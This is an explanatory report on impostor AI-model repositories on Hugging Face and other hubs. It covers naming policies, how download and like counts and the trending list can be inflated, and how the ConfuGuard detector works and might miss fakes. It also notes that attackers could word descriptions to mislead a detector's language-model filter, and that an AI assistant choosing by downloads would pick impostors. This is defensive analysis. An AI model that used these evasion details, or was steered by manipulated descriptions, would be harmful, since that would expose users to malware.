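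A list of approved account names works better than the badge for a company's automatic checks. An employee can find each name on the lab's website and add it to the list once. The badge is still a useful extra check while the employee makes the list, especially if they read the domain on the organization's page.

### Hugging Face's rules on names and impersonation

The hub's terms from 2022 don't mention reserving names for well-known companies. However, according to a user in *How to rename my username more than once?*, the hub treats names that differ only in capitalization as the same, so an attacker couldn't register "eleutherai" while "EleutherAI" exists.

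Hugging Face's general rules give it enough authority to remove an impostor. Its 2022 terms require accurate account information, forbid misleading content, and allow the company to remove content or close an account at its own discretion. ConductAtlas' *Account Eligibility and Age Restriction*, part of an archive of companies' terms, shows that in May 2026 Hugging Face still required anyone registering an organization to have authority to act for it.

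A separate content policy covers other parts of an impersonation attack. It bans malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, and infringing other people's intellectual property, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. It also bans fraudulent or intentionally deceptive content.

None of these rules specifies how similar two account names may be, so staff have to decide whether a name like facebook-llama is misleading. Malicious files make the decision easy, but they may appear only after the account has gained followers.

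A ban also doesn't guarantee quick removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes models that users worked together to move to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them. Some of the content may have been hard to judge from a model's files, but the scale shows how much can accumulate on a hub that mostly reviews uploads after publication.

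#### Reporting an impostor

Anyone can report a repository through a menu on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the possible reasons as an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else, with no separate option for impersonation. Submitting the form opens a public discussion, whereas a report about a comment goes to the moderation team.

A public report can warn visitors who open the discussions, but it also alerts the attacker. A security researcher who wants to examine the attacker's servers before they disappear may therefore prefer to contact Hugging Face privately.

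If an impostor infringes a company's rights, the company can send Hugging Face a takedown notice. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, if the uploader objects, Hugging Face checks that the objection meets the legal requirements and then informs the company, which has 14 US business days to take legal action. Hugging Face can remove the content or suspend the account.

This process suits copyright complaints better than complaints about impersonation. Many labs publish models under licences that let other people copy and alter them, so an impostor may be allowed to republish the weights and much of the accompanying text. What the impostor does wrong is pretend to be the lab or add malware. A complaint about a company's name or logo is more likely to involve trademark law, and the outcome can depend on whether people would be confused.

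#### Recovering the Debian name

A 2025 case shows how an organization can recover its name without a legal dispute. Debian is a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux. On 5 May, Christian Kastner noticed that somebody had registered "debian" on Hugging Face. He asked on a project mailing list whether a member controlled the account (Kastner, 2025, *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*).

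Kastner contacted Hugging Face a week later and, in response, created a temporary organization called DebianOrg. Hugging Face required it to have at least five members before he continued with the claim. Kastner had overlooked this requirement and had to ask other volunteers to join manually, because adding a debian.org email address to their profiles did not automatically add them to the group.

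Hugging Face then transferred the name, and Kastner later received a notification that another user with a debian.org address had joined automatically. He did not say who had originally registered the name or suggest that they had used it maliciously.

The hub has been less accommodating about personal usernames. In *Claiming inactive username*, someone who asked for an apparently abandoned one was told that Hugging Face does not remove inactive accounts or transfer their names. Hugging Face may treat organizations differently from personal accounts, or it may have chosen to help Debian because the project is well known. Debian also had a recognised domain and enough volunteers to meet the five-member requirement, both of which a small research group might lack.

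### Naming rules on GitHub, npm and PyPI

GitHub has a more explicit rule against false names. Its impersonation policy forbids using "a deceptively similar username, organization name, or other namespace" to mislead people, as well as copying another user's picture or profile. GitHub says a similar username isn't necessarily impersonation and that it considers the context. Under this rule, someone could file a complaint about an account like facebook-llama before it uploaded anything malicious.

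GitHub gives names to whoever claims them first. According to its username policy, it does not release a name just because the account looks inactive, since some activity is not public, but it makes an exception for trademark complaints. A company with a registered trademark therefore has a clearer route to its name than a volunteer project without one.

The npm registry forbids registering package, user or organization names merely to reserve them, but npm's *Dispute Resolution* says the registry does not proactively look for such squatting. The policy lets trademark owners report a "confusingly similar package, org, or user account name", which covers both parts of a two-part address.

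After the crossenv attack in 2017, npm began blocking new package names that differ from existing ones only in punctuation. If "react-native" exists, other users can publish "reactnative" or "react_native" only under their own account name, as in @username/reactnative.

That exception limits what Hugging Face could gain by copying the rule. Nearly every repository on Hugging Face already has an account name in its address, so blocking similar repository names would stop many legitimate copies without stopping anyone from registering an account that impersonates a publisher. Hugging Face would have to compare account names instead, which would catch meta_llama as an imitation of meta-llama but miss facebook-llama.

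PyPI's acceptable-use policy bans impersonating another person or entity. A separate policy, PEP 541, lets administrators remove packages that are malicious, violate a trademark or exist only to occupy a name. It also tells applicants in advance how they can take over an abandoned package, though the process is slow. Administrators try to reach the owner at least three times over six weeks, and the applicant has to meet other conditions, such as showing that their own project is a suitable replacement.

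PyPI also reviews requests for organization accounts. Doing the same on Hugging Face would make impersonation harder, but it would delay many harmless groups.

ClawHub, a hub for add-on skills used by AI agents, has a form for disputes over names. OpenClaw, the project behind the hub, lists reasons to file a claim, including a package that "appears to impersonate a project", a name that matches the claimant's GitHub organization, and an owner who cannot be reached. Staff can reserve, transfer, hide or quarantine a name. With a similar form on Hugging Face, Kastner would have known at the start what evidence to collect.

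### How other model hubs identify publishers

Model hubs differ in who may publish and in what happens when a user gives a model's name without its owner:

| Hub | Who can publish publicly | Main clue to the publisher | What a bare model name does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone with an account | Account name and, for some organizations, a badge | Works for a few older models, such as gpt2 |
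| ModelScope | Anyone with an account | Account name | Normally needs an owner's name |
| Ollama | Ollama in its main library, and users under their own names | Whether the address includes a username | Loads the model from the main library |
| Kaggle | Anyone with an account | Owner's name | Needs an owner's name |
| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | NVIDIA and publishers it accepts | Publisher's name | Needs the publisher's part of the address |

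Hugging Face used to host some famous models without an account name. It later moved them to organizations but kept the old addresses working. A program that requests "gpt2", for instance, receives openai-community/gpt2. The hub controls these old names, so an attacker can't register one with a new account.

Model names without a username are much more common on Ollama, a program and service for running models on one's own computer. The command `ollama run llama3.2` loads a model from Ollama's main library, which its staff maintain. Models from other users have the username in front, much as on Hugging Face.

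This gives beginners a fairly safe default, but a bare name does not mean the original lab uploaded the file, because Ollama selects and packages the models in its library, usually in quantized form. A user who types "llama3.2" is trusting Ollama's staff to have used Meta's weights, while a user who copies a command with an unfamiliar username is trusting the owner of that account. The copy of a malicious GGUF model that remained on Ollama in November 2026 shows that user uploads there need the same caution as those on Hugging Face.

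Ollama can also load GGUF files directly from Hugging Face when the address begins with hf.co. Ollama's selection of models for its own library offers no protection in that case, because the files come from whichever Hugging Face account the user names.

Kaggle, Google's data science site, uses longer addresses. For example, google/gemma/transformers/2b gives the owner, model family, software format and version. The extra parts help a program choose the right files, but only "google" identifies the publisher.

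NVIDIA publishes its own models in its catalogue and decides which outside publishers may join them, so an impersonator can't open a free account and immediately publish a fake Llama model. This control also excludes most of the hobbyists whose quantized and fine-tuned models make Hugging Face useful.

PyTorch Hub, one of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied, takes its code from GitHub. In an address like pytorch/vision, "pytorch" is a GitHub account. PyTorch's maintainers review the models listed on the hub's website, but the loading function also accepts unlisted GitHub repositories. Accounts that host unlisted models are therefore subject to GitHub's naming rules and badges.

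### Impersonating a lab on a hub it has not joined

Each hub registers account names separately. A lab that owns its exact name on Hugging Face may have no account on ModelScope or Kaggle, where an outsider can take the same name. The lab's Hugging Face verification badge does not apply on those hubs. A user who trusts the name on one hub may see it on another and assume that the same people control both accounts.

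The risk is greater when software switches hubs without changing the model's address. vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, downloads from Hugging Face by default, but setting the VLLM_USE_MODELSCOPE option makes it use ModelScope instead. The address example-lab/model-7b then refers to an account on ModelScope instead of the one on Hugging Face, and the address doesn't show whether the same lab controls both accounts.

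Alibaba has reduced this risk by opening accounts on several hubs. Qwen's website links to its pages on GitHub, ModelScope, Hugging Face and Kaggle, so users don't have to guess the account names, which are not all the same. Qwen's account is QwenLM on GitHub and Qwen on Hugging Face.

Someone who knows Qwen's GitHub name, QwenLM, could easily assume that the Hugging Face account qwen-llm is official. In June 2026 the account had the display name "Qwen2.5", 18 followers and no published models, and it listed QwenLM as its name on other services. A Qwen team member, a fan or someone planning to impersonate the team may have opened it. Hugging Face lets users add these names to their own profiles, so the mention of QwenLM doesn't prove that the account belongs to the team, but a link from Qwen's own website would.

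A takedown also applies only to the hub that carries it out. Hugging Face can't delete an impostor's account on Ollama, and a trademark owner may have to send a separate complaint to every service that hosts a copy. For the fake Qwen2 models that contained cryptocurrency miners, both Hugging Face and ModelScope had to remove accounts. A lab can avoid some of this work by registering its name on the major hubs before it has anything to publish there, if the hub allows it. npm, for example, prohibits reserving names for later use.

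## Download counts, likes, trending lists and search results

A model's page shows its recent downloads and likes, and users can sort the hub's whole catalogue by either. Visitors who overlook the verification badge or don't know about it may still take these numbers as a sign that a model is trustworthy. An impostor can raise both numbers without having any real users.

### What Hugging Face counts as a download

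According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts a download whenever its servers receive a request for one of certain "query files" in a model's repository. A model often consists of many files, so counting every file would exaggerate how many people had fetched it. The usual query file is config.json, the configuration file that from_pretrained reads before it builds a model. Some libraries have their own rule. For NeMo, the hub counts requests for any file ending in .nemo.

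The hub counts both GET and HEAD requests as downloads. A GET request fetches the file itself, while a HEAD request fetches only its headers, which give details such as the file's size. A program that already has a saved copy can send a HEAD request to check whether the file has changed, so the hub can record a download when no part of the model has been transferred.

This description dates from 2024, but the rule seems unchanged. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user who had gone through the documentation in June 2026 summarised the rule the same way, and a Hugging Face employee thanked the user for the analysis without correcting it.

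The rule makes it easy for one user to produce a large download count. For example, a model's only real user might be a company that runs it on 50 servers, each of which reloads it 20 times a day and requests config.json each time. The download figure on a model's page covers the last 30 days, so it would show 50 × 20 × 30 = 30,000 downloads.

Download totals can be strange. In *🚩 Report*, llama-anon asks whether the counter is faulty because one model shows 758 million downloads in a month, which would be about 58 for each of the 13 million users that Hugging Face reported for 2025. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak describes a private model with 11 downloads that its owner had never used. A staff member replied that the hub's own tool for trying out models loaded them with from_pretrained, which raised the count.

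Under a separate rule for GGUF models, each GGUF file downloaded counts as one download. A repository may offer the same model at several levels of compression, so a user who copies the whole repository adds one download for each version.

The counter can also miss real use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, notes that a company can download a model once, keep its own copy and run a large service from it. This counts as one download. According to a reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a repository's count can stay at zero if it has no recognised query file or if people's software never requests that file. A low count on an impostor repository is therefore poor evidence that nobody has loaded it.

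#### The rule for datasets

Dataset download counts are harder to inflate. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the hub counts all the files one network address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download.

If the company in the example had 50 servers behind one network address, all reloading a dataset at the same times, they would add 600 downloads in a month instead of 30,000. If the servers reloaded at different times, the total would be higher, but one address could add at most about 12 downloads an hour, or 8,640 in 30 days. If each server had its own address, the total could still reach 30,000.

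Using this rule for models would make popularity harder to fake, since an attacker would need many network addresses. It would also undercount some honest users, because everyone in a university or office may share one address. Hugging Face would have to decide whether undercounting them is worse than letting attackers inflate the counts.

#### Who can see more than the total

Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures are "not deduplicated by user". Organizations on the Enterprise Plus plan can buy more detailed logs, which separate GET from HEAD requests and give each user or network address a scrambled identifier. A publisher can use these logs to estimate how many different people or machines fetched its models.

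The logs cover only the publisher's own repositories, so OpenAI could buy them for openai/privacy-filter but not for an impostor's copy. Outsiders can see the download total but not who produced it.

Even all-time download totals, which should only rise, can fall. The user who started the June 2026 thread recorded the totals for three popular models, and all three fell by 3.6 to 10.4 percent between 8 and 13 June. Qwen3.5-4B's total fell by 1.7 million. The Hugging Face employee called this a known issue that the team was working on, but did not give a cause.

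A falling count therefore doesn't prove that the hub has removed fake downloads, though it does remove some, or at least considers doing so. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a note by yjernite from Hugging Face's research-data group, lists several reasons that counts vary, including the handling of spam downloads, saved copies, private networks that hide a user's address, and cloud machines whose addresses change. yjernite advises researchers to treat the counts as a noisy measurement.

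*The ATOM Report* finds that all the other usage data it could obtain correlates strongly with Hugging Face's downloads and shows the same trends, even though bots and repeated automatic requests inflate the totals. Download counts can therefore probably show whether Qwen or Llama is more widely used over a year. But they are weak evidence about a single new repository on its first night, when one person can make most of the requests.

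### The fake Privacy Filter's numbers

Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a fake Privacy Filter repository that copied its page from OpenAI, reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. By then it showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate.

The likes provide the clearest evidence, because each one comes from an account with a visible name. HiddenLayer sorted the names of all 667 accounts:

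| Form of the account name | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First name, hyphen, last name and three digits | 504 | 75.6% |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 | 22.9% |
| Anything else | 10 | 1.5% |

Chance would not lead 657 out of 667 real people to choose names of these two kinds, though any one of them might well do so. Software that creates accounts in bulk would produce this result. The remaining ten accounts could belong to real users or to the attacker.

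HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, so the evidence that they were faked is less direct and consists of the fake likes and the speed. To reach 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, the repository needed an average of nearly four counted requests a second. One computer can easily send small requests at that rate, though nobody has established how the attacker did it or how many repeated requests Hugging Face filters out. If the dataset rule applied, one network address could have added only about 216 downloads in that time, so the attacker would have needed more than 1,100 addresses.

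Neither figure is a count of victims, because a user became one only by running the supplied script on a Windows computer. By default, the hub's counter goes up when someone requests config.json, and it doesn't record whether that person downloaded or ran the script. Security researchers who download a repository to examine it also add to the total.

The ten other likes also don't show that only ten real people saw the page, because most people who use a model never like it. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) selected all public models on the hub in February 2026 that were at least about six months old and at least 300 MiB. Of these 967,002 models, only 66,909, or about 7 percent, had two or more likes.

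#### The count for qwen2-tiny

The fake Qwen2 models had more than 32,000 downloads in total, according to Antipov. MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412 of them, and the other 30 repositories had roughly 4,000 combined.

Pluto Security reasonably warns against counting each download as an infected server. A server may load a model again each time it starts, so a few machines could account for many downloads. The attacker might also have inflated the figure on purpose, but nobody has published evidence of that comparable to the 667 account names.

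A large download count would not have looked odd on a tiny model. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of downloads among models of known size, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as summarised in a Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). *The ATOM Report* notes that automatic requests especially inflate the counts of small models.

#### How few downloads look like a lot

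The summer report also shows that an attacker can stand out with little effort. It found that 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. One server that reloads a model seven times a day produces 210 downloads in a month, more than most models on the hub receive in their lifetime.

In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) had reported that only about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. The hub did not change that much in a few months, so the two reports probably counted differently. By either figure, a model with a few hundred downloads has more than about half of the models on the hub, or a larger share.

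### What determines the trending list and search order

Users can sort models by downloads, likes or trending status, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes in its advice on choosing a language model. Sorting by downloads or likes is simple, though the counts themselves have problems. Sorting by trending status uses a score whose formula Hugging Face does not appear to have published.

In *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked how the sort works and suggested recent downloads, updates and likes as possible factors. The only reply came from another user, who guessed that the answer was not public. However, a reply in *Model download statistics* lists "trendingScore" among the details that a program can request for any model, so the score itself is available.

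In July 2025, Kimi-K2-Instruct, a new model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had the highest trending score on the hub. Its published score was 479, exactly the number of likes it had. It had only 13,356 downloads, while the most downloaded model had 142 million. Recent likes must have counted for much more than downloads at the time, unless the match was a coincidence. The scoring formula may have changed by May 2026, when the fake Privacy Filter reached first place.

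If likes still counted most, the fake got onto the list mainly because of its 667 likes, and the 244,000 downloads mainly reassured people who then opened the page.

A fake model can briefly compete with a famous one on only a few hundred likes if they arrive quickly. The fastest-growing model in the hub's history, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, according to ifeng's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's fall report. That is an average of about 430 a day. The fake Privacy Filter collected likes at a rate of nearly 900 a day, though for less than one day. This comparison makes the fake look more popular than it was, because a popular release gets many of its likes in the first few days.

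The hub does not seem to publish how it ranks search results, and it is unclear whether a verification badge moves a model up. The ranking matters because openai/privacy-filter and Open-OSS/privacy-filter match a search for "privacy-filter" equally well. If popularity decides which is listed first, an attacker with enough fake accounts can put the impostor above the real model.

Hugging Face has a good reason to keep its formulas private, since attackers could use a published one to calculate exactly how many likes to buy. But secrecy offers limited protection, because anyone can compare a model's trending score before and after it gains likes and estimate how likes affect the score. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking how easily someone could manipulate the trending list.

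### From fake likes to real visitors

The trending list gives an attacker a way to turn fake attention into real attention:

1. Accounts that the attacker controls like a new repository, and automatic requests raise its download count.
2. The repository climbs the trending list.
3. People who browse the list see a familiar model name with impressive numbers beside it, and some of them open the page.
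4. Some of these visitors download the model, like it or recommend it to others.
5. Their activity helps to keep the repository on the list, where more people see it.

After the first step, the attacker may not have to pay for anything, because the later activity comes from real users with genuine accounts.

HiddenLayer showed that almost all the likes on the fake Privacy Filter repository came from accounts with machine-made names, and that the repository reached the top of the trending list. The likes probably caused that rise, but nobody has published how many people then opened the page because of its rank. Real visitors don't seem to have added many likes, though they had little time to do so because the hub removed the repository soon after it reached the top.

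Wu and colleagues write that models higher in the hub's lists are easier to find and more likely to be reused. This is plausible, and it is why attackers want a high rank, but the study measured the features of popular models and did not test the effect of moving up a list. Someone could test the claim with Hugging Face's records by comparing visits to the same page at different ranks.

A high rank also raises the attacker's risk of detection, because security companies look at the trending list. Open-OSS/privacy-filter was near the top when HiddenLayer found it. HiddenLayer found the six anthfu repositories only afterwards, about two weeks after their upload. An attacker who keeps repositories obscure may therefore have them last for weeks rather than a day.

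The same visibility makes the trending list a practical place for human checks. Hugging Face can't inspect every new model by hand, but only a few dozen repositories can be near the top at once, so staff could review each one before it appears there. A reviewer could have caught the fake in a minute or two by comparing its address with OpenAI's announcement. Honest new projects would wait a little longer for attention, which seems a minor drawback.

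Hugging Face could also give less weight to likes from new accounts. This would make fake likes harder to get, since an attacker would have to prepare accounts in advance. A campaign that came to light in December 2026 suggests that some attackers already have older accounts.

### Traded stars on GitHub and thousands of spam pages

GitHub's stars resemble Hugging Face's likes. Users click a button to mark a project, and other people take the total as a sign that it is worth using. Attackers can also produce stars in bulk.

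On 1 December 2026, JFrog reported a network of pages offering cheats and similar tools for computer games. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 1,559 GitHub repositories and 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces. Spaces normally host demonstrations of AI models, but they can also serve ordinary web pages, so the attackers did not need an AI model.

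The GitHub repositories belonged to 1,557 accounts, all registered in mid-November. These accounts exchanged about 340,000 stars among themselves, roughly 200 for each repository, so they didn't need to buy fake stars or recruit outside supporters. A visitor who looked at only one repository would see a modest, believable number of stars.

On Hugging Face, 667 likes went to a single Open-OSS repository and helped it reach the top of a public list, whereas the attackers on GitHub spread their stars over more than a thousand repositories. According to JFrog, the purpose was to make days-old projects look trustworthy. This takes far fewer stars per project than a high rank would, and losing one repository does the attackers little harm.

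On Hugging Face, the network used 175 older accounts, most of them created in 2025, with about 20 Spaces each. They also held 201 model repositories, some with the same spam pages and others empty. JFrog believes that the attackers had hijacked some of the accounts. Account age is therefore weak evidence that an account is honest, and many of these would have passed a filter that accepted likes from year-old accounts.

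JFrog traced one of the lures, a supposed tool for the game platform Roblox, from its Space to GitHub and then to an outside download page. There, the attackers told visitors to paste a command into Windows that would fetch and run malicious code. Visitors who chose an ordinary download instead got an installer containing an infostealer built to take browser passwords, login cookies and gaming sessions. As with the fake Privacy Filter, the attack depended on persuading someone to run the code.

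The download page also had false signs of safety. It showed a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, that matched the download, but a match proves only that the visitor received the file the attackers meant to send. The attackers also claimed, in a badge beside the checksum, that none of 72 antivirus programs had found a problem, but there was no scan report to support this.

These pages show how easily someone can fill a hub, but they are not evidence of how common impostor models are, because they did not pose as an AI lab's releases. In the newest wave, a new GitHub repository appeared about every half minute for 11 hours. GitHub had already removed around 500 earlier ones, along with their accounts. The 3,501 Spaces were about one in every 430 on Hugging Face, which had 1.5 million according to its fall report.

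The Hacker News points out that the figures are counts of pages and repositories, not infected machines. JFrog did not establish how many people had run the malware.

### How people choose a model

How well false popularity works depends on how much people rely on popularity when choosing a model. The interviews by Jiang and colleagues give some detail on how engineers select models, but not enough to estimate how many would be misled by a high download count.

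The 12 participants described a similar process. They first decided whether an existing model would suit their task, then selected a candidate, tested it on their own problem and put it to use. Most preferred to look for candidates on a model hub rather than in research papers, and three said the hub's categories for fields and tasks made this easy.

The risk depends partly on where someone starts looking. Engineers who start from a paper or a lab's announcement can often follow a link to the right repository, while those who browse the hub's categories see whatever uploaders have placed there, possibly sorted by popularity. The participants' preference for models from leading technology companies protects them only if they know the company's account name.

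The order of steps that the participants describe makes sense for avoiding models that perform poorly, but testing a model's accuracy comes too late to stop malware that runs when the model loads.

Jiang and colleagues sought interviews with the people who had contributed the most models to Hugging Face, so the participants were not typical users. Each participant had published between 4 and 2,500 models. Beginners probably know fewer publishers by name and so may rely more on downloads and likes.

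#### What popular models have in common

Wu and colleagues ranked 66,909 models by downloads and again by likes, and each time compared the top 10 percent with the bottom 80 percent. The popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and to research papers.

They also trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones using 31 features of a repository, such as the length of its card, the number of files and the size of the model. Given a random model from each group, the best version would rank the popular one higher about 86 percent of the time for downloads and 85 percent for likes.

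An impostor can get many of these features by copying a lab's card, but a long card may not be why people choose a model. Large labs have famous names as well as good documentation, and the names may attract users instead. Wu and colleagues also left out recent models and small repositories, which would exclude most known impostors. A fake that contains only a mining script is far smaller than their 300 MiB minimum.

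A large gap between a model's downloads and likes is weak evidence that either number is inflated. In the same study, the rankings of the 66,909 models by downloads and by likes had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Many honest models are popular by one measure and not by the other. For example, a model that an automatic system loads thousands of times a day may have hardly any likes.

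#### Popularity as a guide to quality

Popularity is an unreliable guide even to how well a genuine model works. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) tested models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. One, german-sentiment-bert, ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by its score on an easy test. The study advises against choosing a model by downloads or likes alone.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* recommends looking at likes together with downloads, trends and benchmark results. This is sensible for comparing legitimate models, since each measure has different faults. For example, if a model has many likes because it is new and exciting, a benchmark may show that it performs less well than the likes suggest.

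The advice works less well against an impostor, because one attacker can be the source of all the measures. The person behind Open-OSS probably controlled the likes and the downloads, and the trending position followed from them. An impostor can also copy the benchmark results from the real model's card. A user who sees all four signs will feel more confident without having learned anything about the publisher.

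### How often users land on an impostor

No published study measures how often someone looking for a lab's official model ends up at an impostor's repository, though this is the most important number in the subject.

Download counts don't reveal the number of victims, as the fake Privacy Filter shows. If 99 percent of its 244,000 downloads were fake, 2,440 would be real. If half of those came from Windows users and one in five of these users ran the script, there would be 244 victims. If 99.9 percent of the downloads were fake, the same assumptions would give about 24. These proportions are invented, and the public figures can't show which result is closer to the truth or rule out a much higher or lower number.

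It is also unknown how many people were looking for OpenAI's model at the time and found the right page. Without that number, even an exact count of people who downloaded the fake would not show whether this was a common mistake.

Hugging Face could probably answer much of this from its own records. It sells logs to publishers, and with similar logs for a removed impostor, it could discard the repeated automatic requests and estimate how many different people had fetched the malicious script. If it keeps records of searches and clicks, it could also check how many of those people had searched for the official model first.

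A summary would be useful even without identifying details. It might show, for instance, that 300 addresses had fetched the script and that 40 percent of those visitors had come from the trending list. Hugging Face could use the same information to warn the people affected, at least those who had logged in.

Outside researchers could instead ask volunteers to find a named lab's model in a copy of the hub that contains a harmless lookalike. They could vary the lookalike's rank, its download count and whether the real account has a badge. The share of volunteers who chose the wrong repository would show how much each of these matters. The result would be approximate, because volunteers may be more careful than usual, or less careful because nothing of their own is at risk.

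Programs also make some of these choices. An AI assistant that searches the hub and picks the model with the most downloads would choose the impostor for every user who made the same request while the impostor led in downloads. The same experiment could include several assistants and report their error rates alongside people's.

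## How lookalike repositories are detected and how many there are

Several research groups have tried to find and count lookalike repositories, but nobody has measured how often users end up at an impostor. Hugging Face has more than three million public models, so researchers need software to pick out suspicious names. Researchers at Purdue University and the security company Socket built ConfuGuard, the best-documented program of this kind that covers the hub.

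Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, describe a process with four main steps:

1. The program makes a list of popular repositories that an attacker might want to imitate.
2. It compares the names of other repositories with those on the list.
3. It looks at the descriptions and histories of the matches and discards the harmless ones.
4. Human analysts review the rest.

### Choosing which names to protect

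A Hugging Face repository goes on the list of popular repositories once it has 1,000 downloads, while a package on npm, PyPI or RubyGems needs 5,000 a week. *TypoSmart* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, counted 13,252 popular repositories on Hugging Face, a little over 1 percent of the 1.1 million on the hub at the time.

ConfuGuard compares each repository below the threshold with every name on the list. It compares a listed repository only with others on the list that have at least ten times as many downloads.

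### Comparing account names and model names

ConfuGuard splits a Hugging Face address at the slash and compares the account name and the model name separately. When it treated the whole address as one name, similar models from the same account looked like imitations of each other.

ConfuGuard measures the similarity of names in two ways. The first is edit distance, with a limit of two edits. This catches EleuterAI but not facebook-llama, which is seven edits from meta-llama. For names like facebook-llama, ConfuGuard uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent names and should be similar for similar names. The underlying program, FastText, builds each list from overlapping fragments of the name, so the lists for meta-llama and facebook-llama both include the fragments of "llama". Jiang and colleagues trained FastText further on about 9.1 million real package and model names.

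To compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, ConfuGuard calculates their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers at matching positions in the two lists. |a| is the length of *a* drawn as an arrow, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

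ConfuGuard's lists have 300 numbers each, but this example uses lists of two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 12 + 12 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

The similarity threshold is 0.9 for account names and 0.99 for model names. The stricter limit makes sense for model names because legitimate ones often differ by only a character or two.

Jiang and colleagues don't say whether a name has to pass both tests or just one. Passing one is probably enough, since they report that the search finds facebook-llama, which fails the edit-distance test.

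ConfuGuard ignores Hugging Face addresses in which both the owner name and the repository name differ from the original. Jiang and colleagues had seen no such attacks on the hub and thought they were unlikely to fool anyone.

### Filtering out harmless matches

Many repositories have similar names for innocent reasons, so ConfuGuard applies more than a dozen rules to each match and combines the results into a risk score. It uses a language model for the rules that involve reading a description or recognizing a publisher.

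An impostor with a copied model card would satisfy some of these rules and fail others:

| What ConfuGuard checks | What makes a repository look harmless | How a new impostor with a copied card would do |
|---|---|---|
| Description | It is clear and complete | Well |
| Licence, contact details and links | They are present | Well |
| Activity | An update in the past 30 days, or more than five versions | Well, because it is new |
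| Relation to the original | It looks like an ordinary copy with no malicious edits | Possibly well |
| Purpose | It does something different from the original | Badly |
| Intent | The description is not a near-copy and has nothing suspicious in it | Badly |
| People | It shares maintainers with the original, or they are well known | Badly, unless the language model confuses the account with the lab |
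| Length of the name | It differs from the original by more than 30 percent | Depends on the name |

The activity rule is odd for this use because every new impostor satisfies it. An impostor that copies a lab's card also gets credit for the lab's documentation. But the rules on purpose and intent had the most influence in Jiang and colleagues' tests, and a word-for-word copy does badly on both.

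Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also use a misleading name or description to make the language model treat a repository as trustworthy.

### PoisonGPT and the fake Privacy Filter under these rules

ConfuGuard's name search would almost certainly flag EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B. The genuine GPT-J-6B is well known and should easily pass 1,000 downloads, the model names are identical, and the account names are one edit apart.

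The filter's result is harder to predict. The names are almost equally long and the two models have the same purpose, which would make the fake look more suspicious. Its recent upload would make it look more legitimate, as would a full description if it had one. The language model might recognise "EleuterAI" as a misspelling or mistake it for the real group. The fake would probably stay on the analysts' list, but only running the tool could confirm that.

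The name search may not catch Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The model name again matches exactly, but "open-oss" is four edits from "openai", twice the limit. Removing the hyphen, as ConfuGuard does before it makes an embedding, still leaves three. A match therefore depends on the two account names having a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. They share "open", but FastText is unreliable with short names. For example, it gives "xml" and "yml" a similarity of only 0.7.

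The length rule is also unclear, because its outcome depends on which names the program measures. "Open-OSS" has eight characters and "openai" has six, a 33 percent difference, which is enough to make the fake look harmless. But the full addresses have 23 and 21 characters, a difference of less than 10 percent.

### Inflated downloads

ConfuGuard might not have compared the fake Privacy Filter with OpenAI's model because the fake had about 244,000 downloads. That is far above the 1,000 that ConfuGuard requires of a trusted repository, so the program would have compared it only with repositories that had at least 2.44 million downloads, ten times as many. OpenAI's model may not have reached that figure within weeks of its release.

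ConfuGuard would also have added the fake to its list of names to protect. If OpenAI's model had fewer than 24,400 downloads at that point, ConfuGuard would then have checked whether OpenAI was imitating Open-OSS. A separate rule that clears trusted organizations would probably have kept it from wrongly flagging OpenAI.

All this assumes that ConfuGuard recorded the inflated download count. Its database updates weekly, but the fake reached the top of the trending list in less than a day, so ConfuGuard could have recorded it before the downloads rose or missed it completely.

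An attacker can get onto the list with far fewer than 244,000 downloads. One computer that requests config.json 34 times a day could add 1,020 downloads in 30 days.

Jiang and colleagues recognise that attackers can inflate popularity, and their partner company removes a repository from the trusted list if its analysts find it suspicious. But the analysts have to notice the repository themselves, because ConfuGuard won't flag one that skips the comparison.

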